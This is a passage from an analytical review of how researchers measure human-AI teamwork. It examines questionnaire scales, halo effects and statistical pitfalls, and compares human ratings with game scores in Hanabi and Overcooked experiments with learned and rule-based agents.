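The self subscale barely distinguishes between partners. Hanabi players rated their own contribution at 4.5 with another person, 4.7 with the rule-based agent and 4.6 with the learned agent, while their ratings of the partner fell from 4.4 to 3.9 to 2.4. They may have contributed equally each time, since the game gives them little choice, or they may think well of themselves. Either way, averaging all nine items reduces the measured difference between the two agents from 1.5 points on the partner subscale to 1.0 on the full scale.

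### Good teamwork or general liking

The team subscale's correlations with perceived competence ranged from 0.53 to 0.77. Attig and colleagues predicted a strong correlation, because an incapable partner is unlikely to feel like a teammate. But people would also produce this result if they rated a partner they liked higher on both measures than one they disliked. Psychologists call this effect of an overall impression on ratings of particular qualities the halo effect.

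One way to tell these apart is to see whether the scale correlates less with ratings that should be less related to it. The cooperativity scale does, a little. Its average correlation was 0.74 with competence and 0.68 with how transparent and predictable the system seemed, against 0.57 with warmth and 0.53 with usefulness. Part of the gap for usefulness probably comes from noise, because the usefulness scale had an alpha of only about 0.7, and unreliable scales correlate less with everything. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas:

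r corrected = r / √(α₁α₂)

This raises 0.53 to about 0.65. For the team subscale, warmth had the same average correlation as transparency and predictability (0.56), contrary to the prediction that warmth would matter more.

The two new scales are also hard to tell apart. With the rule-based Hanabi agent, cooperativity and the team subscale correlated at 0.83, which the same correction raises to about 0.91, though the correction is approximate for rank correlations. With the chatbots, the raw correlations were lower, from 0.63 to 0.73. Attig and colleagues ran separate factor analyses for the two scales. Analysing both sets of items together, along with the competence and warmth items, would test more directly whether people distinguish these concepts.

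General liking for the agent can't explain every rating, though. Hanabi players who rated the learned agent as less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher, so they weren't just marking every item high or low. But how much they liked the agent could still have influenced their ratings of it without affecting how they rated themselves.

The scales ranked the three Hanabi partners as expected, with average cooperativity of 4.1 for the human, 3.7 for the rule-based agent and 2.4 for the learned agent. A single question about liking might well have produced the same ranking. Attig and colleagues did not compare the ratings with the game score, although every Hanabi game produces one, and they list a comparison with task performance as future work. The learned agent had trained with only one partner, and such agents usually play badly with others, so its low ratings could reflect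 poor cooperation, a low score or both. Until someone compares the ratings with performance, the scales can describe how people experienced a partner, but they can't replace a measure of how well the team did.

An earlier experiment gives a clearer sign of a halo effect. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) analysed data from 196 people who each worked with three on-screen robots. One robot adapted while the person was still moving towards a goal, one adapted only after the person arrived, and one stuck to its plan as long as it could. People rated all three on fluency, contribution, trust, capability and perceptiveness. The differences between the robots were about the same on all five ratings (p = 0.93 for the test of whether the differences varied between ratings).

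That alone could mean that the adaptive robot was better in every respect. But half the participants had an adaptive robot that always had the correct goal, while the other half had one that inferred their goal and was wrong about 27% of the time. Wrong guesses should have lowered the perceptiveness rating most, because it included the item "The robot perceived accurately what my goals were". The inferring robot's ratings were 0.36 points lower on average, with no sign that perceptiveness fell further than trust or fluency.

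### Instruments in common use

Few team studies use scales as new as Attig and colleagues'. Many rely on four older instruments.

Guy Hoffman's questionnaire for human-robot teams covers fluency, the robot's contribution, trust, the robot's traits as a teammate and the working alliance between person and robot. A typical item is "The human-robot team worked fluently together." Hoffman also proposed timing measures and checked them against the impressions of people who watched a simulated team. *MAD-TN* (2019) reports that perceived fluency was most strongly related to functional delay (roughly, the wait between one partner finishing an action and the other starting). It also reports that perceived fluency was related to the human's idle time but not to the robot's.

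Those results may not apply to people inside the team. In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), participants tuned how a robot handed them objects, and functional delay fell significantly. But the size of the change in delay was unrelated to how fluent they rated the handovers (r = −0.09). Timing improved without every participant noticing, so measuring it can't simply replace asking people to rate fluency.

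*Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* used a four-item form of Bonnie Muir's trust questionnaire to measure trust in self-driving cars. The items cover how predictable the system is, how dependable it is, how well it will cope with future situations, and how much the person trusts it overall. Because each concept has only one question, researchers can't calculate the reliability of each. An agent can also be predictable without being dependable, for example if it always makes the same mistake.

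The 12-item scale that McGrath and colleagues tested is the most widely used trust scale. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published it in 2000. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database criticised its development. The developers tested single words, then wrote the scale's statements without explaining how they derived them from those words. It is unclear whether they ever tested the statements.

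Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found evidence that the original scale skews answers towards positive ratings, and found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. Item order may be part of the cause, because the original form puts its five negative statements before its seven positive ones. Wilson, Srite and Loiacono (2017), in *A Call for Item-ordering Transparency in Online IS Survey Administration*, note that online surveys can shuffle the items for each person, which removes several biases of this kind. An upward skew has little effect on a comparison between two agents if it affects both equally. It is a bigger problem for a claim that people trust an agent too much, because that claim depends on the level of the rating.

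The Jian scale may also measure something slightly different from trust. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, use a model in which trust is one of six components, and they note that some of the Jian items measure another component, how trustworthy the system seems. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared the scale with one adapted to fit Lee and See's account of trust, and found that the two measure distinct things. Experiments that use different scales can therefore produce different trust results without contradicting each other.

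Most researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, but they score it in different ways, so their results aren't comparable. The original index weights the six ratings by how much each one mattered to the person. Many studies now take a plain average, as *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* did for people working with an industrial robot. Suppose someone rates mental demand at 80 and everything else at 20. The plain average is 30, but if mental demand has a third of the weight, the weighted score is 40.

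### Shortened and invented items

Researchers often change these instruments. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an experiment that shortened Hoffman's trust and contribution scales to save time and reworded the predictability scale. *Enhancing team performance with transfer-learning during real-world human-robot collaboration* (2022) added a trait to the teammate scale and kept only some of the alliance items. *Effect of Human Involvement on Work Performance and Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) measured fluency with two items, one of them about the robot's timing.

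Other researchers write their own questions. Kohn and colleagues found that custom questions were the most common way of measuring trust in automation, and that many studies used only one question. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) wrote a trust scale of 17 to 23 questions for a surveillance game, with an alpha of 0.93. A 20-question scale can reach that alpha with an average correlation between questions of only about 0.4.

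*Coordination with Humans via Strategy Matching* (2022) added up answers about the team's fluency, how that fluency changed, how well the agent understood the person and how predictable the agent was, and reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92. If there was one question on each topic, the answers correlated at about 0.74 on average. That is high for four different qualities, and a halo effect, where people's overall impression shapes all their answers, would produce a correlation like this.

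Shortening a scale can be reasonable. Twelve items are too many to ask after every round, and McGrath and colleagues tested their three-item version in two further experiments before recommending it. But the evidence for the original scale doesn't carry over to a changed one. For this reason, Asiala and McCarthy (2024) rejected three questionnaires about teamwork in healthcare in *Individual Differences and Team Qualities to Measure in a Human-AI Teaming Testbed*, a catalogue of possible measures for a research simulator. The questionnaires had good statistical properties, but their items would need so much rewriting that someone would have to validate the new versions from scratch. Asiala and McCarthy don't report how often researchers skip this validation.

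### One person, one sitting

When the same person rates trust, competence and usefulness one after another, the ratings correlate partly because that person's mood, generosity and habits in using the scale affect all of them. This is called common-method variance.

Suppose 64% of the variation in each of two ratings reflects the concept it is meant to measure, 25% comes from the shared source and the rest is noise. If the two concepts are unrelated, the ratings still correlate at 0.25. If the concepts correlate at 0.5, the ratings correlate at (0.64 × 0.5) + 0.25 = 0.57, instead of the 0.32 expected without the shared source. Researchers rarely know the real percentages. Attig and colleagues acknowledge that a shared source may have inflated their correlations, because participants filled in all the scales in one session.

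The problem is worst for claims that one rating predicts another, such as the claim that people who trust an agent also find it useful. It matters less when each person rates several agents, because a generous rater is generous to all of them and the differences between agents remain. Having each person rate several agents doesn't remove halo effects, because a rater's overall impression of each agent affects all their ratings of that agent.

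Reverse-worded items address one part of the problem, the habit of agreeing with any statement. If someone answers every item one point too high, their average score will be one point too high on a scale with only positive items, such as either of Attig and colleagues' scales. On the Jian scale, where five of the 12 items are negative, it will be only about 0.17 points too high. But negative wording can also create what looks like a separate factor, as it may have done on the Jian scale.

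Collecting the ratings on different days removes the effect of a passing mood, but people's memory of the interaction fades. Attig and colleagues recommend giving their scales right after each interaction, so that people don't mix up their partners, and asking for the comparison ratings at another time. Immediate ratings can also be biased. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people rated their trust in a decision aid after each of 40 memory trials, and their adjustments showed outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. A single rating at the end of a game may therefore depend heavily on whether the team has just won.

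The most effective remedy is to get one of the two measures from outside the questionnaire. An observer can rate the team's fluency, or the software can record how often the person overrode the agent. *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* describes a search-and-rescue simulation that combines questionnaires with monitoring behaviour, response times, heart activity and skin conductance. These additional measures have their own problems of interpretation. For example, people may check on an agent because they distrust it or because they have time to spare.

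### Different partners and different raters

Attig and colleagues wrote a human version of each scale by replacing "the agent" with "the person", so that researchers can compare the two kinds of partner. However, an item may not mean the same thing in both versions. "The agent put aside its goals in favor of me" makes sense when reworded for a person, but it is unclear what goals of its own a card-playing program has to put aside, and participants were unsure how to answer.

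Statisticians test for this by checking whether items have the same loadings for both groups, and whether people with the same underlying attitude give the same average answers. Attig and colleagues checked that one factor fitted each partner's ratings, but don't report these stricter tests. The human scored 0.8 points higher than the rule-based agent on being able to detect difficulties and the same on being predictable, so the overall difference of 0.4 may depend on which items the scale includes.

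Before filling in the questionnaire, participants also learned whether they had played with a person or a program, so their ideas about people and programs could have influenced the ratings. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) instead gave 905 people questionnaires from research on human teams without telling them that some of their teammates were AI, and asked at the end whether they thought each teammate was human. Researchers can therefore compare ratings by what people believed about their teammates as well as by what was true. This design doesn't show whether an item like "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you" means the same thing to someone who knows the teammate is software.

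Novices and experts may also use a scale differently. Asiala and McCarthy describe a risk called beta change, in which people's standards shift with experience and the scale in effect stretches or shrinks. A new Hanabi player might give an agent 6 for playing sensible cards, then 4 after 50 games, having learned what a good partner does. A before-and-after comparison would show trust falling even though the agent hadn't changed. A change in factor loadings can reveal some of these shifts. But if people become stricter on every item, the loadings stay the same, and researchers can't tell from the ratings alone whether the rater became stricter or the agent got worse. Asking novices and experts to rate the same recorded game would help.

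The three samples in Attig and colleagues' work differed widely in how much they liked engaging with technology, with students averaging 3.4 out of 6 and drivers 4.9. But each sample rated a different system, so the data can't show whether students and drivers would have rated the same system the same way.

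## Hanabi experiments: similar scores, different ratings

Hanabi is useful for comparing ratings with reward because every game ends in a score, and players depend so heavily on their partner that they form strong opinions about it. Ho Chit Siu, a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and others ran two such comparisons. In the first, from 2021, one participant scored twice as many points with Other-Play as with SmartBot but still preferred SmartBot. The second, from 2025, had 241 participants and eight agents.

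### How a game is scored

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing the partner. The team tries to build one pile per colour in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Discarding a card or completing a pile earns a token back. A card played out of order is a mistake, and the third mistake ends the game. The score is the sum of the top cards on the piles.

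With so few hints, good players use each one to convey more than its literal meaning. Two players may agree, for example, that a hint about a single card means "play it now". Such agreements are called conventions, and a partner who doesn't know them will misread the hints.

Researchers differ on how to score a game when the team makes a third mistake. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues let the team keep its points in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), while Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues count the game as zero in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). A team that plays 18 cards correctly before its third mistake scores 18 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

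The zero rule makes averages hard to interpret. Dizdarević and colleagues paired several agents with programs that imitate human players. The Other-Play agent averaged 13.91, but its median was 19, so it often did well and sometimes scored nothing. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 9.91 with a median of 0, even when its instructions described human conventions. A person might rate a partner differently after losing a game at 18 points than after losing one with very few points, although both games count as zero.

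### Self-play and cross-play

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give formal definitions of the two scores that researchers use when no people are involved. In simplified notation, let J(A, B) be the average return when agent A moves first and agent B second. Then

SP(A) = J(A, A)

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A, B) + J(B, A)]

To evaluate a training method, researchers run it several times from different random starting points, called seeds, and pair each resulting agent with itself and with the others. The method's self-play score is the average score of agents paired with themselves, and its cross-play score is the average over all other pairs. A large gap between the two means that the agents rely on conventions they share only with their training partners.

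Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. All four start from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), an earlier reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. Two of the methods also train the agent to predict whether its own cards are playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play, all 12 agents | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
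| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD and prediction exercise | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, while the cross-play scores range from near zero to 22. Nolan Bard and colleagues reported the same kind of drop in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), where agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

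A simpler game shows what Other-Play changes. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point, unless it is the one lever worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1 point each time. But a separately trained pair has probably settled on a different one, so agents from the two pairs would match only about one time in nine. Other-Play randomly relabels the nine interchangeable levers for each agent during training, so the agents cannot settle on a particular one of them. They learn to choose the 0.9 lever instead, which a partner they have not trained with can also identify.

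In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable. Relabelling them rules out a convention such as "a blue hint means discard your first card", but not one that treats every colour alike. For example, Hu and colleagues found an Other-Play agent that used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

Cross-play scores also depend on how researchers count the pairs. In a full table of 12 agents, one bad agent appears in 22 of the 132 pairings, or a sixth of them, which is why removing a single agent raises the third method's score by more than three points. Wolski and colleagues point out that reusing each agent in many pairings breaks the independence that confidence intervals require, so they use each agent once per comparison. They tested this in Yokai, another cooperative game, where three of the eight agents from one version of the training program were much weaker than the rest. In a full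 table, those three would have affected 36 of the 56 pairings. Ratings have a similar problem when hundreds of them are about the same few agents.

Even a high cross-play score may not predict how well an agent plays with people. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but 9.15 with people. Other-Play averaged 15.75 with people. People made a third mistake in 85% of games with the self-play agent and 45% with Other-Play.

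An agent can also score higher with people than in self-play. In the published results that Siu and colleagues collected, a rule-based program called Intentional AI averaged 12.6 in self-play but 15.0 with people, almost as much as Other-Play. These figures come from experiments with different conditions, so the comparison is rough. The averages don't include ratings, so they show which agents people score well with but not which ones they would choose.

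### Two agents and 29 people

Siu and colleagues expected Other-Play to get both higher scores and better ratings, because its designers had built it to play with unfamiliar partners. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, explained part of the reasoning in an MIT Lincoln Laboratory article, saying that people generally like something better if they do well with it.

The 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. About half started with each agent. After every game they rated 12 statements from 1 to 7, and at the end they answered eight questions directly comparing the agents. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50. The prize gave participants a reason to care about the score, but their payment did not depend on which agent they said they preferred.

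Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709) after accounting for each participant's own level, their experience, and the order of the games. Scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, probably because people were learning.

A p-value of 0.709 means a difference at least as large as the observed one would be common if the agents were equally good, but it doesn't show that they are. In the same analysis, the estimated change between the first and second sets had a standard error of about 2.0 points. If the comparison between agents was about as precise, a true difference of around four points in either direction would be consistent with the data, and that is a large difference in a game with a maximum score of 25. To show that two agents score about the same, researchers would have to choose the largest difference they are willing to ignore, say two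 points, and collect enough games to rule out anything larger.

Individual totals also varied a lot. One participant scored 57 points more over three games with SmartBot than with Other-Play. The next four largest differences, all of 28 points or more, favoured Other-Play. Some of this variation must be luck, since some decks are much harder than others and Siu and colleagues let the decks vary to cover more of the game.

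The direct comparisons showed much clearer differences. On average, participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it more reliable, a better player and better at understanding the game. All seven differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The eighth question, about mental workload, showed no clear difference. Attig and colleagues predicted the same order for their two Hanabi agents because they expected the learned one to be less transparent and less predictable.

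The laboratory's article reports that all 29 participants clearly preferred SmartBot. The paper reports only that the average preference was significant, which could be true even if a few people chose Other-Play. The strongest players, though, all preferred SmartBot. Three of them had scored 24 in a game with Other-Play. One was the participant with 70 points, another totaled 57 with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot, and the third totaled 68 and 48. The participant with the highest combined total, 68 with Other-Play and 54 with SmartBot, also preferred SmartBot, with a 6 out of 7.

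The ratings after each game are less one-sided. The type of agent significantly affected ratings of teamwork and comfort, but responses to "I do not trust the agent" did not vary significantly with the agent, experience, or the two combined. The finding that people trusted SmartBot more therefore comes from the single comparison at the end.

A direct comparison may detect a small, consistent difference that separate ratings miss. It may also exaggerate one, because someone who has already decided which agent they liked can favour it on every question. Because of this halo effect, the seven answers shouldn't count as seven independent findings. The question about the better player is an example, since the scores don't support choosing either agent.

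### Experts and the learned agent

Participants rated their own Hanabi experience from 1 to 7. Siu and colleagues classed the 19 who answered 6 or 7 as experts and the other ten as novices. The two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experts rated Other-Play lower than novices did on teamwork, comfort, how well the team was playing, and how well player and agent understood each other's intentions. Most of these differences were larger than one standard deviation.

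The tests behind this result treat each person's three ratings of an agent as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. With one data point per person and the same effect sizes, the difference on "The team is playing well" would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold. The other four differences would still be significant, so the split between experts and novices is probably real in this sample.

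Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes their knowledge less useful. As support, they note that experience correlated significantly with the score in games with SmartBot but not in games with Other-Play. This is weak evidence. The two correlations were 0.247 and 0.188, and with fewer than 90 games for each agent a gap that small could easily be chance. (The paper gives p = 0.0023 for the first, but a correlation of that size in so few games corresponds to about 0.02.)

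A simpler explanation is that the experts were reacting to a style of play that didn't follow familiar conventions. Siu and colleagues observe that human players often settle on conventions before a game and review their play afterwards, while Other-Play assumes a partner who has trained to cooperate without any prior agreement. Bard and colleagues describe the hand-coded Hanabi programs they tested as using human-style conventions. An expert would notice at once when a partner ignored those conventions, while a novice who has never learned them would have less to be annoyed about. If this is right, a learned agent with a familiar style wouldn't have bothered the experts.

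### How closely the ratings followed the score

After each game, participants rated two statements about the team's results, "The team is playing well" and "This game went well." These ratings had correlations of 0.275 and 0.280 with the score, so the score accounted for less than 8% of the variation in either. Ratings of "I am playing well" and "The agent is playing poorly" had no significant correlation with the score.

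The ratings of individual players may have done worse because the score measures the whole team. A player who sees a low score has to decide whose fault it was, and two people with the same score can reach opposite conclusions.

The low correlations between the score and ratings of the team are more surprising, because the score is objective. One reason may be that people have different standards. A novice may be pleased with 12 points and an expert disappointed with 18, so pooling their answers makes the ratings look less related to the score than they are for either person. Comparing each person's better games with their worse ones would remove that effect. The random order of the cards also adds noise to the score, which lowers its correlation with any rating.

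These figures show that a designer who had only the answers to "The team is playing well" could tell very little about how many points a particular team had scored.

### When low workload means giving up

People rated their workload no higher with Other-Play than with SmartBot, but a low workload rating often meant that the person had given up. After the agent had ignored several hints, one person said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, comments about giving up were common, and people who considered themselves experts gave up more often.

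People can truthfully report a low workload either because their partner is easy to understand or because they have given up working out which hint to give or what the partner's last move meant. The workload result also rests on one question. Participants filled in the full Task Load Index after each set of games, but Siu and colleagues left those results out of the paper for lack of space.

A record of the moves could help separate the two cases. Dizdarević and colleagues measure communicativeness, the share of turns on which a player gives a hint when a hint token is available. It was 0.47 across about 100,000 two-player games between people. If a participant's workload and communicativeness both fell sharply over three games, they had probably given up, but if they kept hinting at the usual rate as their workload fell, they had more likely learned to work with the agent.

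A person who gives up and stops giving useful hints lowers the team's score, so the score with Other-Play partly reflects how people felt about the agent. Other-Play might have scored higher with partners who kept cooperating. In that case, the two agents' scores would be similar partly because people disliked Other-Play.

Allen suggested that people would trust the agent if it could explain its odd moves, even if its decisions stayed the same. Explanations might raise only the ratings, or they might also raise the score by keeping people from giving up. Researchers would need to measure both to tell which had happened.

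### Eight agents and 241 people

The 2021 experiment tested only one agent of each kind, so it could not show whether people dislike learned agents in general or only Other-Play. The larger experiment, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested eight agents. Those trained with a reinforcement learning method called Off-Belief Learning were among the highest rated, so people don't dislike agents simply because they are learned.

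Off-Belief Learning controls how conventions form by training the agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed, known player. At the first level, that player moves at random, so the agent learns only the literal content of a hint and no private conventions can develop. At each further level, the fixed player is the agent from the level before, so conventions build up one level at a time.

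Off-Belief Learning's results with other agents fit its high ratings. In the three-player game, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play scored 23.98 points in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with a program that imitates people. Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning had much smaller gaps between self-play and cross-play, and at every level they scored higher than Other-Play with the imitating program. In the two-player tests by Dizdarević and colleagues, an Off-Belief agent trained without any human games averaged 21.04 with human-like partners, against 13.91 for Other-Play.

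For these agents, the ratings and the task reward seem to agree, but the evidence comes from separate experiments. Dizdarević and colleagues' human-like programs learned from an online community whose members share a detailed set of conventions, so the programs resemble experts more than novices. The programs also gave no ratings, and the team leaves games with real people to future work.

### What the random agent does to the correlations

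The 2025 study also looked for properties of an agent that predict how people will rate it. Participants rated teamwork on six items, and the researchers added up the ratings. The table shows how that sum correlates with four measures, first for all eight agents and then without the one that moved at random.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the person and agent together | 0.350 | 0.203 |
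| Agent's self-play score | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Agent's inter-algorithm cross-play score | 0.370 | 0.047 |
| Agent's action entropy | −0.086 | 0.301 |

Inter-algorithm cross-play pairs an agent with agents from other training methods. Action entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible moves:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of turns on which the agent makes move a. An agent that always makes the same move has an entropy of 0. The two-player game has 20 moves (five cards to play, five to discard and ten hints), so an agent that chose evenly among them would have the maximum entropy, 4.32 bits.

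Self-play scores predict the ratings better than the scores people achieved with the agents, but only when the random agent is included. Self-play would be a convenient predictor for designers because they can measure it without recruiting anyone. When the random agent is excluded, the scores achieved with people have the higher correlation with the ratings, 0.203 compared with 0.168 for self-play, but the two are too close to separate. Even with 241 fully independent ratings, each correlation would have a margin of error of about 0.12.

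An invented example shows how one agent can have such an effect. Suppose seven agents have self-play scores of 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24, and average ratings of 24, 27, 25, 23, 25, 27 and 24. The correlation is zero. Adding a random agent with a self-play score of 1 and a rating of 10 raises it to 0.93. The higher correlation shows only that people rate a useless partner lower than a competent one.

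Entropy changes in the opposite direction for a similar reason. A random agent has very high entropy and is a poor partner, so including it hides people's tendency to rate the more varied of the other seven agents higher.

According to the study's abstract, the final score predicts preferences less well than measures of action diversity, strategic dominance and the ability to team with other AI. In the figures above, the claims about action diversity and teaming each hold for a different set of agents. With the random agent included, inter-algorithm cross-play (the teaming measure) predicts the ratings slightly better than the score does, and entropy (the diversity measure) has almost no correlation with them. Without the random agent, entropy predicts the ratings better than the score does, and cross-play has almost no correlation with them.

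One reason to keep the random agent is that removing it narrows the range of scores, which lowers correlations even when the underlying relation is unchanged. Ratings may also rise steeply as an agent goes from useless to competent and then level off, in which case both columns describe the same curve. Which column to use depends on the decision. A designer choosing among competent agents needs the second column, where self-play score accounts for less than 3% of the variation in ratings.

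### Hundreds of ratings, eight agents

The score a person and agent reach together varies from game to game, but self-play, cross-play and entropy are properties of the agent. With eight agents, each of these measures has only eight values, however many people take part. Doubling the number of participants would make each agent's average rating more precise, but there would still be only eight agents to compare.

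A significance test that treats all the ratings as independent would therefore give p-values that are too small for these three measures. A sound analysis has to account for similarity among ratings of the same agent and among ratings by the same person. The simplest check is to average the ratings for each agent and correlate the eight averages with the eight values. With eight agents, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and with seven, about 0.75.

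The figures in the table aren't directly comparable with those thresholds, because people disagree about the same agent and an agent-level measure can't account for any of that disagreement. If every agent has the same number of ratings,

r (all ratings) = r (agent averages) × √(share of variation that lies between agents).

If 30% of the variation in ratings lies between the eight agents, the self-play correlation of 0.447 across individual ratings corresponds to 0.82 across the agents' averages, which would be significant. If the share drops to 10% without the random agent, the correlation of 0.168 corresponds to 0.53, which would not be significant. Both shares are assumptions, but they show that a correlation may be low across ratings and still fairly strong across agents, and that seven agents are too few to confirm it.

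The same formula makes it harder to compare measures. The joint score can account for differences between agents and between good and bad games with the same agent, while the self-play score can account only for differences between agents. So a higher correlation for the joint score wouldn't prove that it better predicts which agent people will like.

With so few agents, it is also hard to tell which property people responded to. If the Off-Belief agents happened to make unusually varied moves, entropy would correlate with the ratings even if people cared only about another trait those agents shared, such as giving hints meant literally. Researchers could test this by changing one property of an agent at a time and keeping the rest of its play the same.

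### Dominated moves

A move is dominated if another available move is at least as good whatever the hidden cards are, and better in some cases. Suppose a player knows that one of their cards is useless and that another may still be needed. Discarding either earns a hint token, but discarding the one that may be needed risks losing points, so that move is dominated by discarding the useless card.

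Dominated moves are a plausible cause of low ratings. A person can see the agent's cards and will notice when it throws away a good one for no reason. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's article on the earlier experiment similarly reports that strange or seemingly illogical moves did the most damage to people's trust. Some of those moves may be clever in ways people don't understand, but a dominated move is a mistake by definition, so an agent can stop making them without losing points.

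The 2025 study estimates that an increase of 1 percentage point in dominated discards lowers the teamwork rating by 9 points. But the observed rates ranged only from about 0 to 0.5%, so the estimated difference across that range is at most 4.5 points, and the study has no data at 1%. The decline also has to level off eventually because ratings can't fall below the bottom of the scale. With only eight agents, much of the slope could come from a single agent that made more of these mistakes than the others, and from anything else people disliked about that agent.

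### A forecast inside the rating

For one of the six items in the teamwork rating, participants predict how the team will perform. Someone who has just finished a high-scoring game will probably predict another, so part of the correlation between the rating and the score comes from this item.

The effect could be large. If the forecast correlated with the score at 0.6, the other five items didn't correlate with the score at all, and every pair of items correlated at 0.5, the sum of the six would correlate with the score at 0.13. That is almost two-thirds of the 0.203 found without the random agent, and it would come entirely from the forecast. Leaving the forecast out of the sum would show how strongly people's opinion of the teamwork itself correlates with the score.

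## Other game experiments: when ratings follow the score and when they do not

In the Hanabi experiment with two agents, people clearly preferred one, although the scores did not differ significantly. Experiments with other games have more often found that people prefer the agent they score higher with. Most of these experiments use Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players work in the same kitchen at the same time and can see everything in it.

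### Overcooked and its reward

Micah Carroll and others introduced the research version of Overcooked in 2019, a simplified form of a commercial video game. Two chefs make onion soup by putting three onions in a pot, waiting for the soup to cook, pouring it into a dish and carrying it to the serving counter. Both then receive the same reward. A game lasts a fixed time, so the return depends mostly on how many soups the team delivers.

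Raw scores can't be compared across studies because the size of the reward differs. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) gives 1 point per dish, while *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives 20. *Beyond Partner Diversity* also rewards intermediate steps, with 3 points for each onion, 5 for taking the soup out of the pot and 20 for serving it. A served soup is worth 34 points in total, and a team can earn points for soup it never serves.

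The kitchen layout also affects how well the score reflects a partner's ability. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the ingredients and plates from the pots and serving counter, so neither player can make soup alone. In Cramped Room, both players share a small space with one pot and can score well with little coordination. When one player can do most of the work, a capable person can make up for a poor partner, and the score won't show it. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that people playing with an AI tended to deliver the dishes themselves instead of putting onions in the pot, with no observable change in overall performance.

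### Agents that win on both measures

McDonald and Gonzalez trained an agent with a method they call Behavior Shaping. During training, the agent received an extra reward or penalty for putting an onion in a pot, plating a soup or delivering it. The sizes of these rewards and penalties changed at random between practice games. The agent could see them, so it learned many styles of play, and it practised with partners whose styles varied in the same way.

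In the first experiment, 59 people compared this agent, with the extras set to zero, to one trained by ordinary self-play. They made the comparison twice in each of five kitchens, playing for 45 seconds with each agent and then saying which they preferred. The new agent scored higher in four kitchens, and people preferred it in the same four.

The exception was the Forced Coordination kitchen, where the new agent did not raise the score and people did not prefer it. Only one chef there handles the pots, plates and deliveries, so changing the rewards for those actions gives the other chef little useful practice. This result is some evidence that people's preference depends on the score. But an agent that scores higher also tends to get in the way less, and two agents in five kitchens are too few to tell whether people were responding to the higher score or to having the agent in their way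 less.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with 130 students. Each student played with their new agent and one of four others in five kitchens. After each game, the students rated the teamwork, the agent's contribution and how well they understood its intentions. In three kitchens that reward cooperation, the new agent had the best scores and the best ratings. In Cramped Room, all the agents except one trained by self-play had similar scores and ratings.

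In a fifth, ring-shaped kitchen, a rival agent was slightly ahead in both score and ratings with people. Li and colleagues attribute its ratings to its always circling anticlockwise, which let people avoid it by going the other way. They say this predictability gave people misconceptions about how much it contributed. But because the rival also scored slightly more, the ratings may have been right, and its predictability may have helped the score too.

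*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same agreement between ratings and score for six agents and 73 people. The agent with the highest return also ranked highest on adaptability, and people found it less frustrating and less likely to interfere.

### What control over the partner is worth

The second experiment by McDonald and Gonzalez held the score constant and varied whether people could see and change the agent's settings. Its 116 participants played with three versions of the same agent and earned a bonus for every dish. With the controllable version, they decided before each round whether to encourage, discourage or leave neutral two behaviours, potting onions and delivering dishes. The fixed version displayed its settings but didn't let people change them, and the hidden version didn't display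 them.

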